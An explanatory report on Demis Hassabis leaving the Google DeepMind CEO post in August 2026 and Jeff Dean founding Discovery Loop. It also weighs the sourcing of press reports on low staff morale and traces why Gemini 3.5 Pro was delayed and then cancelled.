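# Demis Hassabis's exit as Google DeepMind CEO and the reports of low morale and delays

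## What happened to the leadership of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026?

On Wednesday 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini AI models. He became the laboratory's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, a newly created post. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over running it day to day. The same day, Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and a Google engineer for 27 years, announced that he was leaving to found a company with three colleagues. Alphabet's shares closed about 4% lower.

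Hassabis left the CEO post but stayed at Google, which some coverage makes easy to miss. The Decoder's headline, *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*, is accurate about the two posts, but only Dean, the chief scientist, left Google. The change came while Google's most capable new model was overdue. Five days later, Fortune reported, citing current and former staff, that the change followed months of tension inside the laboratory. Google disputes much of that report.

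### From two laboratories to Gemini 3

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for around $650 million, and Hassabis continued to run it from London, Cai wrote in the Reuters article *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. DeepMind's reputation came more from research than from products. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. It later developed AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work.

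Google had a second AI group in California, Google Brain, which Dean co-founded in 2011 and led separately from Hassabis's team. By then he was already revered inside the company for the systems that let Google spread huge computations over thousands of machines. He built most of those systems with another engineer, Sanjay Ghemawat. In 2017, Google researchers including Noam Shazeer published the paper on the transformer, the network design used by nearly all of today's language models.

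Another company, OpenAI, turned the transformer into a mass product with the chatbot ChatGPT, whose release in late 2022 caught Google off guard. *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元* (刘 and 吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described an internal "code red" and a hurried merger of the two AI groups. Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, announced the merger in April 2023. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become CEO of the combined lab, Google DeepMind (DeepMind for short). Dean would become chief scientist, reporting to Pichai rather than Hassabis, and lead the most important technical projects. The first was a series of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text.

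That series became Gemini, a family of large language models. These programs learn patterns from large amounts of text and other data, and can then answer questions, write prose or produce computer code. Gemini is also the name of Google's chatbot app, which competes with ChatGPT. Each generation of models comes in several sizes. In the Gemini 3 series, the flagship, or most capable model, is called Pro. The Flash models are smaller, faster and cheaper.

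AI companies compete to reach the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time. One measure is the Artificial Analysis index, an independent testing firm's combined score of overall performance. Google returned to the frontier with Gemini 3 in November 2025, though accounts differ on whether it caught up with its competitors or passed them. Cai wrote that the industry widely saw the release as closing the gap with OpenAI and with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Ticks Higher Premarket After Taking Big Hit*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, described Google as vaulting ahead. In both accounts, Google had gone from an emergency to the front of the field in three years.

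It did not stay there long. OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models, cheap Chinese ones gained ground, and at Google's developer conference in May 2026 Pichai and other executives promoted Gemini's low cost rather than its capability. Gemini was furthest behind in agentic coding, in which a model plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human help. By July, according to 刘 and 吕, it had dropped out of the top ten in rankings that emphasise coding and autonomous agents. The flagship model that should have closed this gap, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due in June but was still unreleased on 5 August.

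When the leadership changed, Google's best AI model lagged, but the company was earning a great deal from AI. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which it uses, rents out and sells. Google Cloud, which sells computing power and software to other organisations, including rival AI labs, had just reported quarterly revenue of $24.8 billion, up 82% in a year.

### What the two memos announced

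Google published two messages to staff on its blog that Wednesday, one from Pichai and one from Hassabis. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, the two men agree on the facts but differ a little in emphasis.

Pichai presented the change as a way to do two jobs at once. He wrote that Google had to speed up and stay at the frontier, and that there had also never been a more important moment to shape the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and science. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. Pichai added that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on engagements outside the company, and that the two of them had "been long discussing" a role that would let him focus fully on AGI.

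Hassabis told staff that the decision was his own. He said he had worked towards AGI all his life, felt it was now close, and wanted time for "the big picture", so he would hand over his day-to-day operational duties. He would instead work with Pichai on strategic and global questions about AGI, advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders from DeepMind's new London offices, and put more effort into Isomorphic Labs, where he remains chief executive. Isomorphic is a drug discovery company that Alphabet spun out of DeepMind to build on AlphaFold. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startups*, it raised $600 million in its first outside funding round in 2025 and has partnerships with the drug makers Novartis and Eli Lilly.

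In practice, Hassabis has far less direct authority over staff in his new job. He no longer runs the teams that build Gemini, but advises the man who does. An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai that Hassabis would have few direct reports and would explore research and strategy on the effects of AGI on society.

Nobody took over the title of CEO. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai, and remained Google's chief AI architect. He oversees the development of the Gemini models, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. He is a 13-year insider who started DeepMind's deep learning team and led the work on WaveNet, which generates speech, and on DQN, a program that learned on its own to play Atari video games. Constantin (2026) remarked in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* that nobody had questioned the choice.

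He was also closer to the commercial side than Hassabis. A source with direct knowledge told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had been more directly involved in DeepMind's joint work with Google Cloud, and that senior Cloud leaders welcomed his promotion because they expected it to steer Gemini towards products. This is one unnamed person's account, but Kavukcuoglu's message to staff has a similar emphasis. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes him as wanting "the clearest possible path" to delivering the Gemini roadmap and calling for "absolute intention and velocity". Some DeepMind employees took the lower title as a sign that the lab was losing standing within Google.

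*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune that day, described the change as formalising his shift away from daily management. Hassabis's own message supports this. He wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". If that is right, the announcement changed titles more than it changed who made the daily decisions about Gemini. Nolan wrote that Hassabis was stepping down and Axios that he was stepping aside, while Pichai wrote that he was "stepping up", in a post on X reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Leadership Shuffle* (2026).

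Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the delayed flagship model, Pro, in his memo. Pichai listed good news about Flash, a new cybersecurity model and Gemma, the family of smaller models that anyone can download, and otherwise referred only to "the areas where we need to improve". Hassabis skipped Gemini 3.5 and praised the progress on Gemini 4. Few chief executives would mention a delay in a message of this kind, so the omission proves nothing about motive, and the memos don't show whether the delay contributed to the leadership changes. Alphabet gave Reuters no details on what had prompted them.

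### The four who left for Discovery Loop

Pichai did not mention departures until near the end of his message, where he thanked Dean for "an incredible 27-year run" and wrote that Dean and Ghemawat were launching an independent company. The company, Discovery Loop, had a website live the same day. Constantin noticed that it listed two founders besides Dean and Ghemawat: Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind vice president.

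The omission of Vinyals was important because he, Dean and Shazeer had jointly led the development of Gemini until June. Shazeer went to OpenAI that month, less than two years after Google had paid billions to hire him and his team back from a startup. Dean and Vinyals resigned on the day Google named the executive who would be responsible for Gemini 4, so none of the three remained.

Google lost a lot of experience with these four people, though their exit hardly changes the share of staff leaving a company that by Dean's count has more than 190,000 employees. Dean joined in 1999, when Google had a few dozen staff at most, and he and Ghemawat worked on much of the infrastructure that the company still runs on. In 2014, Vinyals, Le and Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a paper on training neural networks to turn one sequence of words into another. It became a foundation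 of machine translation and then of language models more widely. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told Reuters that the loss of the four "will leave a mark for some time".

Discovery Loop aims to automate research. A scientist proposes a hypothesis, runs an experiment, evaluates the result, learns from it and begins again. The founders want AI systems to repeat this loop thousands of times, with many experiments running in parallel. The company's stated mission, according to the launch thread excerpted in Jacobs and Dean's *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*, is to automate machine learning, science and engineering. Machine learning comes first, partly because the company can use its systems to speed up its own work. Dean thinks the method could also help with nearly all of the 14 "grand challenges" that the US National Academy of Engineering has set out.

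The company is a public benefit corporation, an American legal form for profit-seeking businesses whose directors must also weigh a declared public purpose against shareholders' returns. This fits the reason Dean gave for leaving. He told the New York Times that outside a public company he and his co-founders might make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. In a later talk, quoted in Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*, he spoke of choices made for "the broader societal good".

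The four left Google on good enough terms for it to become a founding investor in their startup and its cloud partner. The two companies also plan to work together on a research framework for machine learning systems. Pichai did not say how large Google's stake is. GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend* adds that Google will supply computing power for at least the first year. The Decoder at first suspected a quarrel because Dean's launch announcement did not thank Google. Dean removed most of the basis for that suspicion when he posted a warm farewell to his colleagues, which The Decoder added to the top of its article.

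A Google spokesperson told Axios that Hassabis's and Dean's moves were not connected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*). The known history of the moves is consistent with that. Pichai and Hassabis had been discussing a new role for a long time, whereas Dean told Wired that the idea for Discovery Loop had come together only in recent weeks, and Jordan Jacobs of the investment firm Radical Ventures wrote that the team had pitched to his firm a few weeks before the launch. Pichai still announced both changes in one message, and Alphabet declined to tell Reuters why they coincided. The company may have brought one forward to match the other, or may have wanted to release all the bad news on one day. There is no evidence that either departure caused the other.

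On 2 December 2026 the startup closed a $1.2 billion seed round, normally a young company's first and smallest. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led it and Alphabet invested again, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. More than 200 individuals also invested. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) lists among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna. By then the team had 43 people and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents work on the company's own models and infrastructure. It had also begun sharing early results with a few firms. Dean gave no date for a product.

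Discovery Loop did not disclose the valuation the investors had agreed to. In September, Business Insider had reported talks at $50 billion, weeks after the company had sought money at about $10 billion. Mint's summary of that report says the terms could still change. Figures like these show why researchers find pre-IPO equity (shares in a company not yet listed on a stock exchange) so attractive. Its value can multiply in a way that the value of shares in a giant like Alphabet cannot.

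### How far the shares fell

Reports of the day put the fall in Alphabet's share price at either 4% or 5%, and both figures were correct at different times. The non-voting Class C shares closed at $360.13, down $15.22, or 4.05%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). *Dow closes at record high as tech losses drag S&P 500* (Avcioglu, 2026) and Troise's closing report for the Associated Press also give 4%.

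The larger number comes from the middle of the session. *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026), which Investing.com published at 12:17 p.m., gives a session low of 5.4%. Nolan's article, which reports a fall of "around 5%", is timestamped 2:43 p.m., more than an hour before the New York markets close. The shares then recovered part of the loss, and 刘 and 吕 reported a fall of more than 5% at the low and more than 4% at the close. They put the lost market value at over $180 billion, while Asianet Newsable put it at over $185 billion.

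The wider market accounted for little of the 4% drop, since the S&P 500 fell by only 0.17% that day and the Nasdaq Composite by 0.83%. Briefing.com attributed the drop to the Wall Street Journal's report that Dean was leaving and did not mention Hassabis. Investing.com also led with Dean. Because the two announcements reached investors within hours of each other, nobody can tell how much of the drop each one caused, and it would be a mistake to treat the drop as investors' judgment of Hassabis.

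Investors had mixed opinions. Alphabet's shares were up nearly 1% in early trading on Thursday. Daniel Newman, who heads the research firm Futurum Group, said that Google was "way bigger than any individual at this point". The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla publicly praised Google's record in AI, which Asianet Newsable took as a sign of confidence. Khosla was not a neutral judge, because his firm was then leading the investment in Discovery Loop, and Alphabet was also an investor.

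Alphabet's shares had worse days in 2026. On 22 June they closed down around 5%, and the company lost about $264 billion in value, after Shazeer left and Jumper went to Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* called it the steepest one-day fall since May 2025. On 23 July the shares fell 7%, after second-quarter results in which the company raised its planned capital expenditure for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion. This spending on lasting assets, mostly data centres and chips, had already pushed free cash flow, the cash left over from operations after such spending, to minus $5.9 billion, the first negative quarter since the company went public. Pichai had also given no date for the next model.

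The largest fall in Alphabet's share price came in late October, nearly three months after the leadership change at DeepMind. Financial Express' *$500 bn wiped out* reports a one-day drop of 12.6%, the worst in Alphabet's history, after third-quarter results showed that revenue had missed forecasts and free cash flow had fallen to minus $9.07 billion.

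## What did Fortune report, and how good is its evidence?

On 10 August 2026, five days after the leadership change, Fortune published a long article by Nolan, who had also covered the change on the day it happened. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described a laboratory where tension had been building well before Hassabis gave up the CEO post.

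Fortune's account begins in the summer of 2025, when, one engineer told Nolan, Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat, and gave too little priority to Gemini's coding ability. Anthropic and OpenAI moved ahead in coding, and the engineers blame that neglect for Gemini 3.5 Pro's missed release dates. Being behind again hurt morale and made rivals' offers more tempting. Several famous researchers left, and many of those who stayed worked long hours to catch up. Pichai then reorganised the lab, which employees saw as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

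The dispute over defence work is less clearly part of this chain. In April 2026 Google signed a deal that lets the US military use Gemini on classified networks, and some staff protested, resigned or tried to form a union. But Nolan reports that many employees barely noticed the deal, and she does not link the deal to the late models.

### Who spoke to Fortune

Nolan's inside information came from four anonymous sources, three current employees and one former employee. The current employees seem to be the people the article calls the first, second and third engineer. The third engineer is the source for the claims about the neglect of coding in 2025 and the 60-hour weeks. The complaint about Hassabis's absence comes partly from the third engineer and partly from the former employee. The article also names two DeepMind researchers, Alex Turner and Andreas Kirsch, but Nolan took their criticism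 of the military deal from their public posts.

The named outsider is Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He is well placed to compare Google's models with others, but he did not comment on morale or on why Hassabis changed jobs. He was also less gloomy than the headline, telling Nolan that Google could do very well in AI overall without having the best model. A Google spokesperson responded to most of the criticisms.

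Nolan makes seven main claims, and they differ a great deal in how far an outsider can check them:

| Claim | Who says it | Google's reply to Fortune | Public record that could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late models | Nolan, from the missed dates | Gemini 3.5 Pro is in testing and the next generation is under way | Google's promised date and its list of released models |
| Neglected coding | Three engineers; Hill-Smith on the gap with rivals | Google needs to improve and its teams are working on it | Independent coding tests |
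| Departures | Staff, on why colleagues left | People regularly move between technology companies | Researchers' announcements of new jobs; attrition rates |
| Overwork | The third engineer, on long hours and burnout | AI is intensely competitive, and some researchers say publicly that they are excited | Very little |
| Absent leadership | The third engineer and the former employee | Hassabis is often in the London office and regularly visits Mountain View | Very little |
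| Defence dispute | Turner and Kirsch in public; an open letter with more than 580 signatures | Union talks are at an early stage and Google will negotiate in good faith | The letter, the posts and the union's request for recognition |
| Power moving to California | Three engineers | Disputed: London stays important and DeepMind keeps its own leadership and research autonomy | Reporting lines, and where teams and senior jobs go |

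Google conceded the point about coding, which makes that claim about as solid as a claim from unnamed engineers can be. It did not deny that the flagship was late or that people worked long hours, but a company's failure to deny something is weak evidence that it is true. Google flatly disputed that Hassabis was absent and that power had shifted to California. The claim about his absence is nearly impossible to check from outside, because nobody publishes a record of who is in the office.

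The delay can be confirmed without anonymous sources. Southern (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*, pointed out in mid-July that Google had expected the model to be out by then. On 3 September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that the flagship had still not been released. Nolan's August article is a little imprecise, counting three missed deadlines but identifying only two, one in June and one in mid-July.

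### The other inside reports

Bloomberg had published a similar account on 16 July, based on ten current and former Google employees. According to The Next Web's summary, *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*, they described growing frustration, competing factions and a flagship model that fell short of Google's internal goals for coding. Perfil's *Google retrasa el lanzamiento de Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a Spanish version of the Bloomberg article, adds that Google involves many departments in preparing each launch, which often causes delays. Having ten sources gives the report weight, but not all ten supported every claim in it. Only one of them said that a change to Gemini's training data in late June had disappointing results.

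Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, published a week later, drew on half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees. Turner, who had resigned in June over Google's military contracts, was one of the few to speak on the record. He said that Hassabis lacked the consistent presence among staff that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have. The claim of absent leadership therefore has at least one named source. Google disputed that low morale was causing shortfalls in its models. It also said that a smaller share of its AI staff was leaving than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered AI jobs accepted them.

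Axios and Fortune both reported low morale but differed on cause and effect. Axios' sources said that poor morale was contributing to the delays, while Fortune's said that technical trouble and the feeling of playing catch-up had hurt morale. Both accounts could be true, with each problem worsening the other, but neither article confirms the other's claim about cause.

On the evening of the change, Semafor published *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026). It cited two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said that nobody had pushed him out. People described this way are often friends or close colleagues. They may know far more about the decision than an engineer does, but they also have more reason to make it look good.

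Bloomberg reported on why a model was late, Axios on how staff felt, and Semafor on why one man changed jobs. Fortune tried to cover all three subjects with four insiders, fewer than Bloomberg or Axios had for their narrower stories.

### What their agreement is worth

Bloomberg, Axios and Fortune together interviewed at most about 20 current and former employees. The total would be only ten if everyone who spoke to Axios or Fortune also spoke to Bloomberg. The actual number is probably somewhere in between, but nobody outside the three newsrooms can work it out.

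The Fortune and Axios reports may not be independent. A DeepMind employee who worked on model training told Axios that Google had neglected agentic coding while it rushed to defend its search business from ChatGPT. Less than three weeks later, the third engineer gave Nolan nearly the same explanation. The two sources may be the same person, two people repeating what everybody in the office says, or two people who each saw the same mistake being made. The second report adds much to the first only in the last case.

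Reporters also drew on each other's work, so four of the articles rest on only two sets of interviews. Axios cited Bloomberg for the length of the delay. The Next Web's *Google's Gemini delay exposes a deeper problem* (2026) then summarised Axios, including the part that came from Bloomberg. Reuters repeated Bloomberg's findings on 16 July, crediting Bloomberg and relying on the same ten employees.

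Axios' sources feared retaliation, and the people Bloomberg interviewed for an earlier article in April weren't authorized to speak. A contented engineer has little reason to take such a risk. The researchers Google cited as publicly excited about their work have the opposite incentive, since praising an employer in public carries no risk and may help a career. Neither group is a fair sample, and no one can tell from such interviews what share of the lab was unhappy.

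A story about morale or delays can depend heavily on which insiders a reporter reaches. In the autumn, Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reported that people with direct access to the work on Gemini 4 said the model struggled with certain coding tasks. Another employee familiar with model development denied this and described a "large consensus" inside Google that the model was at the frontier. A reporter with four sources could easily have reached only one of these camps, and all the insiders in the story would then have agreed.

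The agreement still has some value. The concern about coding is well supported because it was reported early and some people put their names to it. Bloomberg reported it in April, more than three months before the leadership change, in an article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026). Those quoted included Kathy Korevec, who had overseen Jules, one of Google's coding tools, and had written publicly of "fragmentation" and of teams solving similar problems in parallel. Korevec had just joined OpenAI and so was hardly neutral, but had nothing to gain from anonymity. Google's later admission to Fortune also supports the concern.

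People who explain an event after it has happened tend to remember the warning signs and forget the rest. The employees who complained to Bloomberg and Axios in July about a late model and a tired workforce can't have done this with Hassabis's exit, because it had not happened yet. Nolan's sources gave at least some of their quotes in the five days after a surprise announcement, when many of their colleagues were upset. The July reports make these sources more credible where they repeat what others had said then, but not where they interpret the reshuffle itself.

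The most persuasive agreement among the sources is that Hassabis's role shrank gradually. The second engineer, who spoke of a "big internal debacle", told Nolan that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. The people close to Hassabis told Albergotti that he had been handing over his daily duties for a year. In mid-August, Reuters' *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader* cited five sources who said Kavukcuoglu had taken charge of model development more than a year before. A critic of Google's management and friends of Hassabis have little reason to invent the same gradual handover, though they differ on whether Hassabis gave the work away or Google took it from him.

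### Did the tension cause the exit?

Fortune's evidence that DeepMind was under strain before 5 August is good, and other evidence backs it up. Alphabet's shares fell more than 3% on Bloomberg's July report. Deborah Mary Sophia and Kenrick Cai of Reuters reported in *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race* that Pichai used an earnings call on 22 July, two weeks before the reshuffle, to answer the charge that Google was falling behind. He probably would not have done so if nobody had been worried about it.

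The headline makes a bigger claim than the article does, that stalled models and burnout "led to the unraveling" of the lab. Because it appeared five days after Hassabis gave up the CEO post, many readers would take the unraveling to include his exit. The body of the article never uses the word "unraveling". The first engineer, who disliked the change, called the loss of independence a "small step".

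The article makes the case for cause and effect in only two sentences, both hedged. The second engineer said that the trouble "might have also contributed to speeding up" the shift of power, and added that Google generally responds to failing projects with a big reorganisation. Nolan suggested that Mountain View "may well have run out of patience". The first is an informed guess from someone who knows how Google behaves, and the second is a reporter's inference. Nolan does not say that any of the four insiders took part in the decision or heard about it from Pichai or Hassabis. The article describes the London staff as shocked by the news, which suggests that the engineers there knew little about what their superiors were discussing.

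Fortune linked the troubles to the exit before the long article appeared. On 5 August, the page description of Nolan's first report described the restructuring as "following" model delays and high-profile departures. The order of events is correct, but it is easy to read as an explanation. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026), a shorter version from 13 August, was more careful. It lists the same troubles and Google's objection to the claim about London, but does not say that the troubles caused the exit.

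Other retellings were less careful. Six days after the article appeared, Sen (2026), in the Fortune newsletter *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*, called it "deeply sourced" and repeated the word "unraveling". The newsletter also credited the former employee with saying that Hassabis was rarely seen in the Gemini area of the London office. In the original, a current engineer said only that they could not recall ever seeing him there, so the newsletter named the wrong source and turned one person's experience into a general claim.

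To show that the troubles caused the exit, a reporter would need a witness to the discussions, a document, or at least the date when Pichai and Hassabis began planning the change. Albergotti's sources come closest to giving a date. If they are right that the move was at least a year in the making, it began by August 2025, months before Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by a deadline it later missed. In that case, the troubles of 2026 could not have started the handover, though they could still have hastened it, which is all the second engineer suggested.

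## Why was Gemini 3.5 Pro late?

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. On 30 September 2026, a spokesperson said Google no longer planned to, according to The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). That same day, Google announced Argon, the flagship of its next generation, Gemini 4. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, had already written on 7 August that Google had "silently canceled" 3.5 Pro and was promoting Gemini 4 in its place (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, 2026).

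### From the promise to the cancellation

Google made its only public promise about 3.5 Pro on 19 May at I/O, its developer conference. Its blog post that day, *Gemini 3.5*, introduced 3.5 Flash and said the company was "hard at work" on 3.5 Pro. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*, the post added that Google was already using Pro internally and looked forward to "rolling it out next month". Over the summer Google released more Flash models instead. When 3.7 Flash came out on 13 August, Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) noted that the previous Flash was only three weeks old and that Pro had still not been released.

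| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February | Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro, its last Pro model before the delay | Bloomberg |
| 19 May | Google releases 3.5 Flash and promises 3.5 Pro for June | Search Engine Journal |
| Late June | Google changes Gemini's training data to improve its coding, with disappointing results | The Next Web |
| 30 June | The promised month ends without 3.5 Pro | Search Engine Journal |
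| Mid-July | A second date passes | Nolan |
| 16 July | Bloomberg reports the delay; Google says it is testing 3.5 Pro with partners | The Next Web |
| Late July | Google releases 3.6 Flash | Axios |
| 7 August | SemiAnalysis reports that Google has cancelled 3.5 Pro | Kan and colleagues |
| 10 August | Fortune quotes Google as saying that 3.5 Pro is in testing | Nolan |
| 13 August | Google releases 3.7 Flash | Axios |
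| 2 September | Google releases 3.8 Flash, its fourth Flash model in 106 days; its website still lists 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" | Fortune |
| 30 September | Google says it will not release 3.5 Pro | The Korea Times |

The third missed deadline in Nolan's count remains unknown. Tom's Guide's *Google : son IA la plus puissante a 3 mois de retard* (2026) also gives three and credits the number to Bloomberg's July article, but The Next Web and Reuters mention no count in their summaries of that article. One candidate is the May conference, where many people expected Google to release the model, although Google had not promised to.

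The mid-July date is also doubtful. On 6 July the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn ran a story about a rumoured release on 17 July, which is listed among the related articles under 杨's *谷歌大跌5%！报道：Gemini旗舰模型发布延期，编程能力提升不及预期*. Search Engine Journal noted after the June date had passed that Google had not named a new month. Google therefore missed one public deadline, and any others were internal targets or rumours.

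On 16 July, Babu of Reuters repeated Bloomberg's phrase "months behind schedule", though the promised June release was only 16 days overdue. The phrase makes more sense if Google's internal schedule called for an earlier release, perhaps at the conference in May.

It is also unclear when Google gave up on the model. Three days after SemiAnalysis declared 3.5 Pro cancelled, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that it was in testing. SemiAnalysis may have heard of a decision that Google was not ready to admit, or it may have made an early guess that turned out to be right. IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) relayed the claim to Chinese readers on 11 August but softened it, saying that Google might have shelved the model. The article also reports that 3.5 Pro appeared in public once, in July, on Arena, a site where people compare AI models. A user's screenshot indicated that it was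 gone after 30 minutes, during which the user had run one test.

A court case may eventually establish the dates. On 2 October an investor filed a proposed class action in California, accusing Pichai of making the launch seem on track while Google was getting "disappointing training results", according to *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag* (Varona, 2026). The wording is very close to that of Bloomberg's July article, so the accusation may rest on the same unnamed employee and adds little evidence for now.

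### Too little better than Flash

The immediate cause of the delay was that the model wasn't good enough. Bloomberg reported that it fell short in coding, and Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that Google discarded several Pro candidates because they did not improve enough on Flash. Customers have little reason to pay extra for a Pro model that is only slightly better.

Each better or cheaper version of Flash also raised the standard that a new Pro had to meet. Willison wrote in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that Google charged developers $1.50 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that 3.5 Flash read and $9 per million that it wrote. That was three times the price of 3 Flash Preview and not far below 3.1 Pro's $2 and $12. Google then improved Flash three more times by early September, and by the last of these releases it charged only 75 cents and $3.75.

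Google tried to repair the model by changing its training data in late June. Li (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*, took this as a sign that Google had restarted part of the work after the conference, where it had said on stage that Pro was "showing great improvements". This reading is reasonable, but nobody has reported what data Google changed or how much of the training it repeated. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Bloomberg that training runs for such a model can cost as much as $400 million, though that figure is not an estimate for 3.5 Pro.

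Fixing a Pro model also takes longer than fixing Flash. People who spoke to the Journal said Flash needs less computing power to modify, so several teams can try different ideas at once. Some insiders also blamed a general shortage of computing power at DeepMind, which would have made this worse.

Tom's Guide reports other problems: the model made things up, used too many tokens and failed at complex tasks with several steps. It adds that some teams even talked of dropping the existing base models and starting again. These details would be very important if true, but The Next Web and 杨 mention none of them in their much longer summaries of Bloomberg's article. Tom's Guide also names 9to5Google as a source, and Li wrote there that it was unclear how the model performed outside coding.

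Bloomberg's sources blamed the delay on the model's coding. Government review held up other companies' models that summer, but it probably doesn't explain Google's delay, because a model that officials were holding back would not have needed new training data. According to Babu, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after requests from the US government, which was worried about misuse, and launched it in July. Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after an export control order on 12 June, and the government lifted the restrictions late that month. Google told Reuters that it was "productively engaged" with the government.

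### Why coding mattered, and why Google trailed in it

By 2026 coding agents had become the basis for products unrelated to programming. Nolan gives the example of Cowork, which Anthropic built on the same technology as Claude Code, its tool for programmers. People who cannot program use Cowork for multi-step office work, such as organising files or drafting documents. OpenAI was moving in the same direction with Codex, its own coding agent, and with a "super app" intended as the single entry point to all its AI tools. An agent that can plan a change to a program, make it, notice an error and try again can use much the same skills on a folder of invoices. A company with a weak coding model therefore had a poor foundation for such products.

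Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had another reason to want better coding models. He told employees they were a step towards AI that improves itself, and in a memo he urged DeepMind to turn its models into "primary developers" of code, according to a report by The Information that Fortune summarised. In September Google said that long-running loops of AI agents had helped to evaluate and refine 3.8 Flash. If such loops work, a lab that is behind in coding may also fall behind in how fast it improves its models.

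The engineers say Google put search and chat first in the summer of 2025, but someone senior was also thinking about coding. Kan and colleagues point out that Google made a deal for the startup Windsurf that July so that it could build its own platform for agentic coding. They say the platform has not got far since.

Pichai gave a different explanation in May 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, he said Google was "a bit behind" on agentic coding and linked this to its lack of a coding product like those that give competitors useful data. The maker of a popular coding tool can see which suggestions programmers accept, which they correct and where the model gets stuck, and can use that to train the next model. This explanation fits the engineers' account, because a company that gives coding low priority one year will have few coding users to learn from the next.

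Google also limited what it could learn from its own programmers. According to 杨, it at first restricted employees from using Gemini to write or analyse code, because it feared that secret code would leak into the training data. It later relaxed the rule, but by then it had lost many chances to experiment. Former employees told Bloomberg that some engineers also resisted because they believed that people should write any code that matters.

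Li wrote that by April 2026, AI was generating 75% of Google's new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn. This figure measures how much Google's engineers use AI, but it is weak evidence of how good Gemini is compared with its rivals. Only teams doing cutting-edge research had permission to use Anthropic's Claude, so most engineers could not have chosen it even if they preferred it.

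Competing products inside Google made things harder. DeepMind (AI Studio), Google Cloud (Vertex) and the Android team (Android Studio) were all building AI coding tools for outside developers. Siegler's *Google (Again) Clearly Needs to Unite Their AI Clans* quotes Bloomberg's reporting on the results. Two former employees said that competing factions had slowed Brin and others who wanted to move faster on coding. Other people described products that struggled to get the resources they needed. If Pichai is right about the value of user data, splitting developers across three products would also have made that problem worse.

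These rivalries explain the weakness in coding better than they explain the missing model. Siegler notes that people also blamed bureaucracy for Google's slow start against ChatGPT, yet the company still reached the front of the field with Gemini 3. Google also released four Flash models in 106 days under the same bureaucracy, and the first went into the Gemini app and Google Search on the day of its release. Slow approvals would have delayed Flash as well as Pro, but Pro was late because Google had no version of it worth releasing.

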